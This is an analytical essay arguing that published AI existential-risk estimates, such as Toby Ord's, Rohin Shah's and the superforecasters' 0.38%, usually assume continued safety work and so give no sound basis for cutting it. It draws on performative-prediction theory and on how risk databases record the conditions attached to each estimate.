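# AI risk forecasts that assume continued safety work, and their use as reasons to cut it

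## What a risk estimate assumes about precautions

For some years, researchers, philosophers and forecasters have published estimates of the probability that artificial intelligence will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. The figures differ widely. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, the philosopher Toby Ord recalled that his book had put the risk from unaligned AI (systems whose aims depart from what people want) at 1 in 10 over the next hundred years. Some forecasters give less than 1 in 100. People cite such numbers when they argue about mitigation, which means anything that makes a catastrophe less likely or less severe, including safety research, regulation, monitoring, security and public vigilance.

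Whether a low risk estimate is a good reason to drop precautions depends on how the forecaster arrived at it. Precautions cost money and slow down work that people want, and nobody should pay much to ward off a remote danger. But the danger may be remote only because of the precautions. Suppose an engineer inspects a warehouse, sees the sprinklers, and puts the yearly chance of a serious fire at 1 in 1,000. That estimate gives the owner no reason to remove the sprinklers, because it is the risk with them in place.

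A low estimate of AI catastrophe may well assume that safety work will continue. A forecaster asked "how likely is it that AI causes human extinction this century?" normally gives an all-things-considered estimate, a probability that averages over everything the forecaster expects, including how much mitigation there will be. A conditional estimate rests on a stated assumption, such as a specific level of mitigation. Readers make a mistake when they treat an all-things-considered estimate as the risk that would remain after safety work is cut.

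### What a decision to cut depends on

Write r(m) for the probability of catastrophe if someone set mitigation at level m and nothing else about the world differed beforehand. The forecaster doesn't know which level the world will end up with, and so gives each level a probability q(m). The all-things-considered estimate p is then the average of the risks, weighted by those probabilities:

p = Σ q(m) × r(m)

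(This is exact only if the level of mitigation gives no further clue to how dangerous AI is, since the risk in a world that happens to have little mitigation can differ from the risk that a deliberate cut would produce.)

Someone considering cutting mitigation from a high level to a low one needs a different quantity, r(low) − r(high), which is how much the cut would raise the probability of catastrophe. The savings have to justify that increase. Nobody can calculate it from p, because the average of two numbers doesn't determine the difference between them.

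As a made-up example, if the risk from AI is 2% with mitigation and 10% without it, and mitigation has a 90% chance of continuing, then the overall risk is p = 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%. A forecaster who accepts these numbers would be right to publish 2.8%. Mitigation lowers the risk by 8 percentage points, nearly three times the published figure. A reader who takes 2.8 points as the most that mitigation could remove would therefore underestimate its benefit.

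Plenty of other pairs of risks produce the same headline. Each row below averages to 2.8% when mitigation has a 90% chance of continuing.

| Risk with mitigation | Risk without mitigation | What cutting adds |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1% | −2 points |
| 2.8% | 2.8% | 0 points |
| 2.5% | 5.5% | 3 points |
| 2% | 10% | 8 points |
| 1% | 19% | 18 points |
| 0% | 28% | 28 points |

In the top row, mitigation increases the risk, as it might if clumsy regulation drove the riskiest work to places with weaker precautions, so cutting mitigation would be a good idea even if it saved no money. The bottom row is the worst case, because the risk without mitigation cannot exceed 28%, which is p (2.8%) divided by the chance that mitigation lapses (10%).

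That ceiling rises as the forecaster becomes surer that mitigation will continue. If the forecaster is 95% sure, the same 2.8% is compatible with a risk of up to 56% without mitigation. At 97.2% or above there is no ceiling, because the forecaster could believe that catastrophe is certain without mitigation and still publish 2.8%. A very low estimate from someone with great faith in institutions is therefore close to useless as evidence about what would happen if those institutions stopped working on the problem.

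A particular cut may still be justified, because the gap may be small or the mitigation may cost more than the gap is worth. Cuts are also rarely total. If a government trims a research budget by a tenth, the relevant difference is between r at the present level and r at a slightly lower one, which could be close to zero if the last tenth of the money was going to poor projects. These are all claims about r, and a person who wants to cut has to argue for them separately.

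### When readers act on the forecast

So far we have assumed that publishing the forecast does not change the 90% chance that mitigation continues. But if readers take a low risk estimate as a reason to cut safety work, the forecast is self-undermining, because publishing it lowers that chance and makes the forecast less accurate.

The readers in the example follow a simple rule, which is also invented. The chance that mitigation continues is 10 times the published risk, up to 100%. If the published risk is 1%, mitigation has a 10% chance of continuing. If the published risk is 10% or more, mitigation is certain to continue.

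The forecaster publishes an estimate of 2.8%. The chance that mitigation continues then drops from 90% to 28%, which raises the true risk to 0.28 × 2% + 0.72 × 10%, or about 7.8%. The forecaster was right about both the danger and the world's plans at the time, but people changed those plans after reading the estimate.

Suppose the forecaster notices and corrects the forecast to 7.8%. That alarms people, mitigation now has a 78% chance of continuing, and the true risk falls to 3.8%. A further correction to 3.8% reassures them again and raises the risk to 7.0%. Correcting the forecast to 7.0% then lowers the risk to 4.4%. Each correction overshoots by a little less than the one before, and the forecasts approach about 5.6%. At that figure, mitigation has a 56% chance of continuing and the resulting risk is 5.6%, so no further correction is needed. A forecast that remains correct after people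 have reacted to it is self-consistent. The forecaster can also find it directly by solving P = 10% − 0.8P, where P is the published figure.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) contains a small model in which a near-certain forecast pushes the true probability back towards 50%, because supporters may not bother to vote if their candidate seems sure to win. Reassuring forecasts about AI could similarly raise the risk if funders and regulators respond by doing less.

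### When a self-consistent forecast exists

A number like 5.6% may not always exist. The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought in 1928 that it generally doesn't. According to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), he argued that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would set off economic activity that made the forecast wrong.

Grunberg and Modigliani answered him in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), which dealt with market prices. Herbert Simon answered him the same year in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions*, which dealt with polls that sway voters. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished a private prediction, which changes nothing because the forecaster keeps it quiet, from a public one. They asked when a public prediction can come true even though people respond to it.

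If R(P) is the true risk that results when the forecaster publishes P, a forecast is self-consistent when P = R(P). Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a version of Simon's proof that such a forecast exists, which can be drawn in a square. The published forecast runs from 0% to 100% along the bottom, the resulting true risk runs from 0% to 100% up the side, and the two are equal along the diagonal. A curve from the left edge to the right edge shows the true risk that follows each forecast. If the curve is unbroken and stays inside the square, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and a forecast published at that value comes true. In the invented example, the curve starts at 10% on the left edge, ends at 2% on the right edge, and meets the diagonal at 5.6%.

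The theorem requires R to be continuous, so that a tiny change in the published number makes only a tiny change in the result. Grunberg and Modigliani believed that the social world normally meets this condition. *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions* (Rochberg, 1967), a RAND Corporation paper, reprints their conclusion, which is more modest than its reputation. They call boundedness and continuity sufficient but not necessary, and they say outright that they have proved nothing about whether anyone can make a correct private prediction in the first place. That is a large gap for AI, because the theorem assumes a forecaster who already knows r(high), r(low) and how the public will respond.

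Other writers have doubted that reactions are continuous. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites Henshel (1995) as an example of the view that smooth reaction functions misdescribe social life, so the theorem hardly ever applies. Continuity seems likely to fail in policy, because officials and funders like cut-offs. Suppose the readers in the example keep mitigation if the published risk is 5% or more and drop it otherwise. Any published figure below 5% then leads to a true risk of 10%, and any figure of 5% or more leads to a true risk of 2%, so no published figure can be accurate.

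Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives a similar example. The true chance is one percentage point above the forecast when the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point below it when the forecast is higher than 50%, so no forecast is exactly right. He notes that such jumps can really occur, because school counsellors often give extra attention to students whose predicted probabilities fall below a fixed threshold.

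Perdomo's solution is to randomise the forecast. With the 5% cut-off, the forecaster could publish 5% five times out of eight and slightly under 5% the other three times. The true risk then averages 5%, and the forecast averages almost the same. Each individual forecast is still badly wrong, since the true risk is either 2% or 10%. Perdomo proves that forecasters can find such forecasts efficiently, however abruptly the reaction changes with the forecast, but his method learns from many rounds of forecast and outcome, which forecasters of human extinction would not have.

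In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied Grunberg and Modigliani's question in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. Jordan found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster relies on a very narrow class of data.

Even where a self-consistent forecast exists, finding it requires a lot of knowledge. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, stresses that the forecaster must know, among other things, how far people will believe the announcement, because each degree of belief gives a different answer. The example supports his point, since the self-consistent forecast is 7.1% if the chance that mitigation continues is 5 times the published risk instead of 10, and 3.8% if it is 20 times.

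At 20 times, trial and error stops working too. A forecaster who starts at 2.8% and keeps correcting goes to 5.5%, then 2%, then 6.8%, and then alternates between 2% and 6.8%, although a forecast of 3.8% would have been accurate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner set out the corresponding theorem for machine-learning models that engineers repeatedly retrain on data influenced by the models' predictions. Retraining is guaranteed to converge only if the data respond weakly enough to the predictions. It is hard to see how anyone could measure the response to AI forecasts well enough to know whether it meets that condition.

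### Why the self-consistent forecast need not be the best one to publish

Suppose the forecaster does somehow know R and publishes 5.6%. The forecast is accurate, because the risk of catastrophe is then 5.6%. A forecast of 10% would have been false but would have left everyone safer, because readers would have kept all the mitigation and the true risk would have been 2%.

Researchers who study this kind of feedback call a forecast stable if it looks best on the data it helped produce. They call it optimal if no other forecast would have done better, with each judged on the data it would have produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable forecasts to echo chambers. The forecaster later observes nothing that contradicts them, even though a better forecast may have been possible.

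A forecaster scored only on accuracy can sometimes do better by announcing a forecast that is not self-consistent. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied strictly proper scoring rules, which reward honest forecasts most when forecasts don't influence events. For every such rule, they found cases where exactly one self-consistent forecast exists but the forecaster would score higher by announcing a different one.

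This happens in the invented example. The forecaster can be scored by squared error, which is the square of the difference between the published probability and the outcome (1 for a catastrophe, 0 for none), so lower is better. Publishing the self-consistent 5.6% gives an expected score of about 0.052. Publishing 10%, which lowers the true risk to 2%, gives 0.026. Rare events are easier to score well on, and here this outweighs the penalty for overstating the risk. A forecaster paid only for accuracy would therefore publish a number he or she knew to be false.

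In that example the temptation pushes towards safety, but it can also push away from it. If readers instead keep working on mitigation when the published risk is below 5% and give up in despair when it is 5% or more, two forecasts are self-consistent, 2% and 10%. A forecaster who publishes 10% will be right, but will have helped to cause the extra risk. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a stock-market version, in which a model predicts a decline, investors who trust the model sell, and prices fall. Self-consistency doesn't prevent outcomes like this, and anyone who publishes frightening numbers about AI should probably worry a little about readers who respond with fatalism.

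Rochberg saw drawbacks in forecasters skewing their numbers to get the reaction they want. A forecaster who becomes known for inaccuracy loses influence over later decisions, and people give little weight to predictions plainly made for effect. A more honest remedy is to publish both conditional numbers. "2% with mitigation, 10% without" stays correct however the readers in the example behave, because their reaction changes only which of the two risks they face.

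Rochberg also wrote that the warning "If A isn't done, then B will happen" is often shorthand for a weaker claim, and one of his examples adds that A will almost certainly be done. Similarly, a forecaster who thinks B would be likely without A, but expects A to be done, may publish a low all-things-considered estimate of B without stating either belief. A reader who sees only the estimate may conclude that A is unnecessary.

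### Two reasons why an estimate can be low, or fall

The argument for cutting safety work is not always self-defeating, depending on why the risk estimate is low. Ord drew the relevant distinction when discussing climate change. He thought the existential risk from it had fallen since he wrote his book, and he gave two different kinds of reason.

Ord gave two reasons why the risk from climate change had fallen. The first was that humanity's response to the threat had brought emissions below what they would have been without one. The second was a new estimate of climate sensitivity, which is roughly how many degrees of warming would follow if the concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled from its pre-industrial level. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had long given a likely range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C, then narrowed it to between 2.5°C and 4°C, which made extreme warming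 less plausible. The range narrowed because scientists had come to understand climate sensitivity better, not because anyone had changed it. Ord called the first drop in risk causal, because people had brought it about. He called the second evidential, his term for cases where risks look lower because "we've discovered that they always were."

The difference matters to anyone setting a budget for safety work. In the invented example, the forecaster might halve the estimate a year later, from 2.8% to 1.4%, while still giving mitigation a 90% chance of continuing. If the estimate fell because safety work improved, the risk without mitigation is still 10%, and the risk with it has dropped to about 0.4%. Cutting mitigation would then add 9.6 percentage points of risk, up from 8 the year before, so the precautions have become more valuable. If the estimate fell because researchers discovered that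 AI had been half as dangerous as they feared at every level of mitigation, the risks are 1% with mitigation and 5% without it. Cutting would then add 4 points, so the precautions are worth half as much as before.

The argument for cutting precautions undermines itself only when those precautions keep the estimate low, because acting on the argument then makes its premise false. If the danger was always small, r is small at every level of mitigation, including none, and the estimate still holds after the cut. Some people do think that AI can't cause an existential catastrophe, whatever anyone does about it. They may be wrong, but their case for spending less isn't circular. They have to defend a small r(low), and quoting someone else's small p doesn't establish that.

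People make a related mistake about the past, called the preparedness paradox, when precautions work and they conclude from the small amount of harm that the precautions were never necessary. They can make the same mistake in advance if a forecast predicts little harm because it assumes that precautions will continue.

In the climate case, Ord could tell the two reasons apart because scientists estimate emissions and sensitivity separately. The reasons behind an estimate of AI risk are seldom as easy to separate. A forecaster can give a low number partly because they believe advanced systems will be easy to control and partly because they believe people will work hard to control them, and a reader who has only the number can't tell how much each belief contributed.

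## Estimates by Toby Ord and Rohin Shah, with and without further action

Toby Ord and the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah each published an early estimate of AI risk, stated what they assumed about mitigation, and gave a second estimate for a world with less of it. Their figures date from 2019 and 2020, so they are not current forecasts. They are still useful because they show how much mitigation a forecaster can take for granted and how easily other people drop that assumption when they repeat the number.

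### What Ord's figures include

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord gave a 1 in 10 chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a hundred years, and a 1 in 6 chance of one from any cause in the same period. Both are all-things-considered estimates. Ord wrote that he had allowed for people responding to the risks as they grew, and that his figures would have been "substantially higher" if he had assumed business as usual.

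Ord gave about 1 in 3 as his best guess for the total risk under business as usual in a podcast interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). He compared the century to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun. He thought people would probably remove one of them, and could remove both if they really tried.

Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, asked whether business as usual meant that people would keep doing roughly what they were doing or that they would do nothing at all. Ord meant that they would carry on as they were. His 1 in 3 estimate therefore assumes the precautions people were already taking in 2020, and the gap between 1 in 6 and 1 in 3 is the added risk if they do no more than that. If people did less, the total risk would presumably be above 1 in 3, and neither of Ord's estimates covers that case.

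The 1 in 3 also covers all the risks combined, so it doesn't show how much the figure for AI would rise. If every risk doubled, AI's would go from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5. If only AI's risk rose, it would reach about 28% (treating the risks as independent). Both figures are calculated from Ord's numbers and are not his own estimates.

Ord expected a response because he thought the danger would become hard to ignore. He thought people would see how powerful AI and biotechnology were as they matured, and that near misses would probably alert anyone who had not been listening. He also hoped that people already worried about these risks would persuade others before then. His 1 in 10 estimate therefore depends partly on people becoming alarmed about AI, so it is odd to cite it as a reason not to be alarmed.

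Ord arrived at the 1 in 10 by multiplying two guesses, about a 50% chance that humanity would create something more intelligent than itself this century and a 20% chance that humanity would then lose control of its future. The 20% is conditional only on the technology arriving, so it still accounts for the precautions Ord expected people to take.

### Shah's estimates with and without longtermists

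In August 2019, the research group AI Impacts interviewed Shah, then a PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley. According to the transcript, *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, Asya Bergal asked him how likely it was that things would go well by default, "without additional intervention by us doing safety research or something like that". He said 80% to 90%, then settled on about 90%. By "us" she meant roughly the longtermists, who give priority to the long-run future and did much of the early work on catastrophic AI risk. Shah's answer therefore implied about a 10% chance of disaster without further help from them.

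That condition removes much less mitigation than it may seem to. Shah's main reason for confidence was that AI would probably improve gradually, so systems would fail in small ways before they could fail in catastrophic ones, and AI researchers would notice the small failures and fix their causes. He gave the example of fairness, which drew a great deal of research after someone noticed that AI systems were treating people unfairly. He also thought that the institutions building AI would be careful, because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. In a later exchange he added that shareholders, governments, laws and public opinion would restrain anyone in charge of a dangerous project.

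All of this is mitigation, and hardly any of it depends on longtermists. Shah saw them as one of many groups that would argue for caution. His 10% is an estimate of the risk without their contribution but with everyone else's.

Shah later wrote, in comments under Bergal's write-up of the interview, that if action by longtermists could halve the risk, his unconditional estimate would be 1 in 20, since he expected them to act. He called this figure "very made up", even more so than his estimate of 1 in 10 without their action. When another commenter asked about the risk if longtermists did more than expected, he guessed 1 in 25 or 1 in 30, because he already expected a lot of effort and thought that each further researcher would add less. If their work proved very successful, he could imagine the risk falling to 1 in 1,000.

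Shah then raised both numbers because he had become more pessimistic about what he called discontinuous takeoff, a sudden jump from AI that is less capable than people to AI that is vastly more capable. In the interview, he had put the chance of doom after such a jump at 70% or perhaps more, but warned that he trusted this number even less than the others. He suggested raising the estimate without longtermists by about 5 percentage points, to roughly 15%, and the estimate with them by about 4, to roughly 9%.

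Shah originally estimated that longtermists' work would reduce the risk from 10% to 5%. He then added 5 percentage points of risk for sudden jumps, of which their work would remove only 1. This fits his general view, since a sudden jump leaves little time to learn from small failures.

Shah roughly guesses that longtermists reduce the risk from 10% to 5%, or in his later estimates from 15% to 9%. The gap slightly understates their value if they do act, because the lower figures are all-things-considered estimates that already include some chance that they won't. But it doesn't measure what would happen if other AI researchers also stopped fixing problems.

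Shah's third estimate is a 33% to 70% chance of human extinction "if literally no one tries to address problems with AI". It appears in AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, a table last modified in December 2023, which took it from a Future of Life Institute podcast, *Rohin Shah on the State of AGI Safety Research in 2021* (2021). Subtracting the 9% suggests that all mitigation together removes between 24 and 61 points of risk, of which longtermists remove about 6. The subtraction is rough, since Shah gave the numbers at different times and may have changed his mind in between. Even so, anyone who took his 10% as the risk without mitigation would probably underestimate that risk by a factor of three or more.

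### How Shah came to be cited as an optimist

Bergal (2019), in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, introduced Shah as "relatively optimistic" and reported that he gave an "unusually large (90%) chance that AI systems will be safe without additional intervention". This shorter wording left out whose intervention was missing and which kind of catastrophe Shah had in mind.

A commenter under Bergal's post noticed that the 90% had appeared with three different descriptions. Shah replied that he had been talking only about adversarial optimisation, in which an AI system pursues a goal that conflicts with what people want, and not, for example, about people deliberately misusing AI. He preferred the longest description, which specified no additional intervention from current longtermists and human extinction through adversarial optimisation. He also advised against taking the number too seriously,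 saying that at another time of day he might have said 80% or 95%, but probably not 70% or 99%.

Another commenter objected to "unusually large", saying that Bergal had given no evidence about what other safety researchers thought, and that a 10% chance of catastrophe is high enough to make someone want to work on the problem. Bergal answered that it was her impression from conversations, mostly with people in the San Francisco Bay Area who worried about AI. Shah thought the claim was broadly true of safety researchers there, especially those at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its pessimism.

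In the interview, Shah called himself optimistic relative to AI alignment researchers and possibly pessimistic relative to the general public. He later guessed that the typical estimate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute might be around 50%, and that the people who cited him as an optimist had a number like that in mind. He thought even an estimate of 5% would have put him on the pessimistic side at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

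The label is also misleading about what Shah wanted people to do. He wrote that from an altruistic point of view the risk ought to be very low, "certainly below 1%", and that his own 10% was far above that. He gave this as the reason he worked on the problem.

### Ord's case against conditioning, and Shah's wording

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he published 1 in 6 as his main figure, instead of 1 in 3, because business as usual is hard to define. A probability normally means your best guess at how likely something is to happen. If you add "assuming that present trends continue", you have to say which trends, and whether they stay at the same level or keep growing at the same rate.

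The definition of business as usual can matter a great deal. Suppose the number of AI safety researchers has been growing by 20% a year (an invented figure). Business as usual could mean either that the number stays the same or that it keeps growing at that rate. After 20 years, there would be about 38 times as many researchers under the second definition as under the first.

Events since 2020 have made Ord's 1 in 3 estimate harder to check. In his 2024 talk, he described how the United States and Britain had set up AI safety institutes, and how 28 countries and the European Union had signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI. He also described a race among the world's largest companies that he feared would push AI developers into riskier releases. Someone checking the estimate would have to decide whether any of this was business as usual from the standpoint of 2020. Checking his 1 in 6 estimate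 doesn't require that judgment, because it depends only on whether humanity suffers an existential catastrophe by 2120.

This is a good argument for publishing the unconditional number, but a weaker one for omitting the conditional number, which Ord included. In the same answer, he suggested that "maybe the headline figure should be one in three", because that was about how much risk people could remove by moving from business as usual to a really serious effort. He evidently thought the idea was clear enough to support a rough number.

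The doubling between Ord's two totals could be meaningful, even though he warned that each of his estimates in the book could easily be three times too high or too low, because the errors in the two totals are probably correlated. If Ord overestimated how dangerous AI is, he overestimated it both with and without a stronger response. The ratio between the totals, which shows how much he thought the response would reduce the risk, could then be more reliable than either total.

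Ord acknowledged that an unconditional estimate, which takes account of whether people follow your advice, "introduces its own challenges". His book was full of advice, so its 1 in 6 estimate could be self-undermining.

Shah's condition, "without action from longtermists", is more definite than business as usual because readers know whose work to leave out. They can draw up a rough list of longtermist researchers and funders and ask what would go undone without them. Shah wrote that Ord preferred not to condition on anything but had liked this wording when they discussed it in person.

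The wording is still ambiguous. The interview question was about no *additional* intervention, which would let existing safety research continue. In the comments, Shah wrote of *no* action from longtermists, which would end that research. Only the second scenario involves less safety work than now, so the difference matters to someone considering a cut. The two scenarios might also have different probabilities, although Shah used 10% for both.

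It has also become harder to say who counts as a longtermist. In 2019, Shah could separate longtermists from the AI researchers he expected to fix problems as they arose. He has since become head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work). When 80,000 Hours interviewed him again in December 2025, the host described him as one of the more influential people to have come out of the AI safety world. Anyone reusing his condition today would have to decide whether to treat his team as longtermists and assume their work doesn't happen, or as ordinary developers whose work continues.

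Ord was therefore right that such conditions are blurry, and Shah's became blurrier within a few years. But by comparing Shah's 10%, even with its loose condition, to his 5%, readers can see that he thought one fairly small group of people could remove about half the risk, which they could not learn from the 5% alone.

### How two lists record the conditions

Most people who come across these estimates find them in lists. Michael Aird, working with the research group Convergence Analysis, compiled a database of existential risk estimates in 2020, and AI Impacts drew heavily on it for its own table. Both lists have space for the conditions attached to an estimate, but record them inconsistently.

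| Estimate | Condition in Aird's 2020 database | Condition in the AI Impacts table | What the forecaster assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 10% | None | None | People respond to the growing risk about as much as Ord expects |
| Shah, 10% | No additional intervention by longtermists, or perhaps none at all | No additional intervention by longtermists doing safety research | Other AI researchers still find and fix problems |
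| Shah, 5% | None | None | Longtermists and everyone else do about as much as Shah expects |

Aird put unconditional and conditional estimates on separate sheets, so Shah's 5% and 10% are on different sheets. He noted that he was interpreting informal comments and that Shah seemed to have moved to about 9% and 15%. Aird's hedge about "additional" intervention shows that he had noticed the ambiguity. He also warned users that it is often hard to tell which conditions an estimate assumes.

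Aird recorded no assumption about mitigation beside Ord's figures. His database's sheet of conditional estimates includes Ord's 20% chance of losing control if superhuman AI arrives, which Aird took from the 80,000 Hours interview. It omits Ord's 1 in 3 estimate of total risk under business as usual, from the same interview. A user could not tell from the database that Ord thought the total risk could double.

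In the AI Impacts table, Ord and Shah each have an entry of 0.1, which makes them look as if they agree. But Ord's 0.1 includes the response that he expects, and Shah's leaves out the longtermists. Shah made a fairer comparison himself. Ord's estimate was 1 in 5 if AGI arrives this century, and his own with longtermist action was about 1 in 20, so they differed by a factor of four. (He added that this was "really not very much" given the uncertainty.)

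Ord's and Shah's estimates may not cover the same risks. Aird distinguished five kinds of AI catastrophe in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020) and could not tell which of them Ord's "unaligned AI" covered. Shah had left out one of the five, AI that faithfully obeys a malicious owner.

The AI Impacts table also has a column headed "Most Recent?", where "Yes" means that the number is both the person's latest public estimate and a best guess rather than a conditional estimate. Anyone who keeps only the "Yes" rows to get one number per person loses the comparisons between more and less mitigation. For the safety researcher Adam Gleave, that keeps his 30% to 40% chance of significant harm with a median amount of safety work, but drops his 60% to 70% without such work and his 10% to 20% with the best possible effort. Aird had left Gleave's estimates out of his database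 because he couldn't tell whether they referred to the chance of harm or the chance that a risk of harm would exist. AI Impacts labels its page an early draft that may contain errors.

Newer lists of people's "p(doom)" have the same weakness. Axios noted in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) that some people use the term to mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. They may differ just as much in the mitigation they expect, and a single number beside each name shows neither difference.

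### Whether Ord or Shah has revised the figures

In February 2024 Ord declined to give new numbers. He said the old ones were rounded, usually to the nearest factor of 10, and none had "moved that far". He saw no clear overall direction for AI risk. He thought the shift to language models had mixed effects, the race between companies was bad, and the improvement in governance was good. His 1 in 10 estimate for AI therefore stood, though the underlying risk could have changed by a factor of two without changing the rounded figure.

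Shah raised his estimate from 5% to about 9% in 2020. AI Impacts still listed 5% as his most recent estimate at the end of 2023 and did not mention the higher figure. According to Wiblin's summary of the December 2025 interview, Shah still expects people to see problems coming, and thinks they can already make progress on overseeing systems more capable than themselves. He also accepts that some risk remains when AI first becomes powerful enough to take over, since methods that worked on weaker systems might fail then.

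## The superforecasters' 0.38% estimate of extinction from AI

One of the most widely quoted low estimates of AI risk is a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100. It is the median answer of a group of superforecasters, people selected for an unusually accurate record on short-range forecasting questions. Ord and Shah both said something about how much mitigation they were assuming, but this estimate comes with no such statement. Some opponents of AI precautions now cite it in policy arguments.

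### How the tournament worked

The superforecasters gave the figure in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June 2022 to 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The tournament had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on particular risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the two groups as having different claims to know about the future. The experts' fields ranged from AI to biology, so only some of them knew much about AI.

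The tournament had four stages. Forecasters first worked alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams. In the last stage they read another team's arguments and could revise their numbers again.

The Institute rewarded accuracy on short-range questions and gave prizes for written reasons that helped others forecast better. It couldn't pay anyone for being right about extinction in 2100. For years after 2030 it used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters also predict the answers of the other superforecasters and experts, and those who predict them most accurately score highest.

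Reciprocal scoring gives forecasters no reason to question an assumption they all share. If most of them assume that governments will regulate dangerous AI, a forecaster can best predict their answers by assuming it too. The people who scored best also tended to give lower risks. Among the top fifth of superforecasters, the median for extinction from AI by 2100 was about 0.09%. The best forecasters might be the least worried, but superforecasters owed their higher scores to predicting each other well, and they are a fairly small social group who talk about forecasts a lot.

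### What the question asked

For the extinction question, participants estimated the probability that AI "will cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by 2030, 2050 and 2100. A separate question covered catastrophe, which Karger, who led the study, explained as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the median answers for 2100.

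| Group | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Catastrophe from AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 2.13% |
| AI experts | 3% | 12% |

Neither question specified a level of mitigation. Forecasters had to use their own expectations about regulation and safety research, so the 0.38% is the median of their all-things-considered estimates.

That is compatible with a much higher risk without mitigation. By the arithmetic in the first section, a forecaster who answered 0.38% and was 95% sure that mitigation would continue could put the risk without it as high as 7.6%. If they were more than about 99.6% sure, they could put it as high as 100%.

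In surveys before and after the tournament, the Institute told the forecasters to assume that no government, institution or private person was currently spending anything to avoid catastrophes, and asked them to divide $50 billion among the various risks. It did not ask them how likely extinction would be in that world.

The surveys also asked how people would divide an extra $10,000, and the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, given existing spending. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share each time. They did the same with the $50 billion, except that superforecasters put nuclear weapons first in the second survey. Superforecasters gave AI the largest share of the extra $10,000 despite their 0.38% estimate, and although they thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely to cause a catastrophe by 2100. The money had to go to one risk or another, so their answers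 don't show that they thought it well spent compared with, say, schools. But the answers do make it awkward to cite superforecasters in support of cutting AI safety work first.

### Reasons that depend on what people do

Each team summarized its members' main arguments, and some of the arguments for low estimates were predictions about how people would respond to the risk. The optimists on one team thought that "regulation and control would develop if/when AI become a risk". A forecaster on another team argued that the countries where most AI researchers want to live could pass laws steering them towards safer work. Members of that team who gave low estimates expected people to be alert enough to the dangers to prevent many of the imagined disasters.

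A third team said that AI safety and alignment had become popular research topics and might well produce breakthroughs. It added that forecasters tend to underrate defence when they have no base rate. The 0.38% that people cite as a reason to cut alignment research is therefore lower partly because some forecasters expected that research to succeed.

Other forecasters assumed that people would restrain AI. They thought that a human would always stay in the loop, or that nobody would hand an AI control of nuclear weapons. One team argued that AI's speed would not help in nuclear war, which involves delays anyway, and that a misread sensor could be disastrous. Another expected the armed forces of the United States, Russia, China and other powers to attack any AI that tried to seize chip supplies and robot factories.

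All of this counts as mitigation, but cutting safety work wouldn't remove all of it. Generals would still have their own reasons to keep control of their weapons, and navies would still exist. Regulation, alignment research and public alertness are much easier to lose, and they are usually what people have in mind when they say the risk is too low to justify the expense.

The forecasters also disagreed about the response. Some thought that people would hand critical systems to AI because it was so much more efficient, or that companies chasing profit would release systems they couldn't govern. Others expected too little spending on safety because the danger sounds strange. These arguments pushed estimates up, so the median already reflects some chance of a poor response.

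### Reasons that don't

According to one team, perhaps the most common argument against extinction was that killing all but 5,000 people is incredibly difficult. Another team noted that about two million people live in the Sahara and roughly 10,000 belong to uncontacted tribes who need nothing from the rest of civilisation. An AI would gain little by hunting them down. A third team compared these people to raccoons, which pose so little threat to an AI that it would have no reason to exterminate them.

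Forecasters also doubted that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time. Some thought that present methods would reach their limits and that further progress would need at least one fundamental breakthrough. Others pointed to earlier predictions of human-level AI that hadn't come true. Some also doubted that an AI would have a motive to cause extinction, since it might prefer to control people, or to look for resources in space, where there are far more of them.

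One participant later recalled a team-mate who believed that human extinction could not happen unless God decided to end the world. An estimate based on that belief would stay the same however much safety funding was cut.

These are good reasons to think that r(low), the risk that would remain if mitigation were cut, is low. If a few thousand people would survive anything an AI did, they would survive whether or not governments regulated it. The delay argument may depend partly on mitigation, because a later arrival leaves more time for safety research and forecasters may expect people to use it. Delay also only postpones some of the danger until after the 2100 cut-off.

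### How much of the 0.38% depends on the response

The tournament didn't measure this. The team write-ups list arguments without weights, and one member could have relied entirely on the argument that remote islanders would survive, while another relied on the argument that regulators would step in. But some of the other numbers give a rough idea of how much the reasons unrelated to mitigation can explain.

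In the survey after the tournament, the Institute asked people to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070. The 78 superforecasters who answered had given a median of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100. With AGI assumed, they gave 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200. So doubts about whether AGI will come in time account for a factor of about four. (The comparison is loose, because the survey asked simply about "human extinction" and didn't repeat the threshold of 5,000 survivors.)

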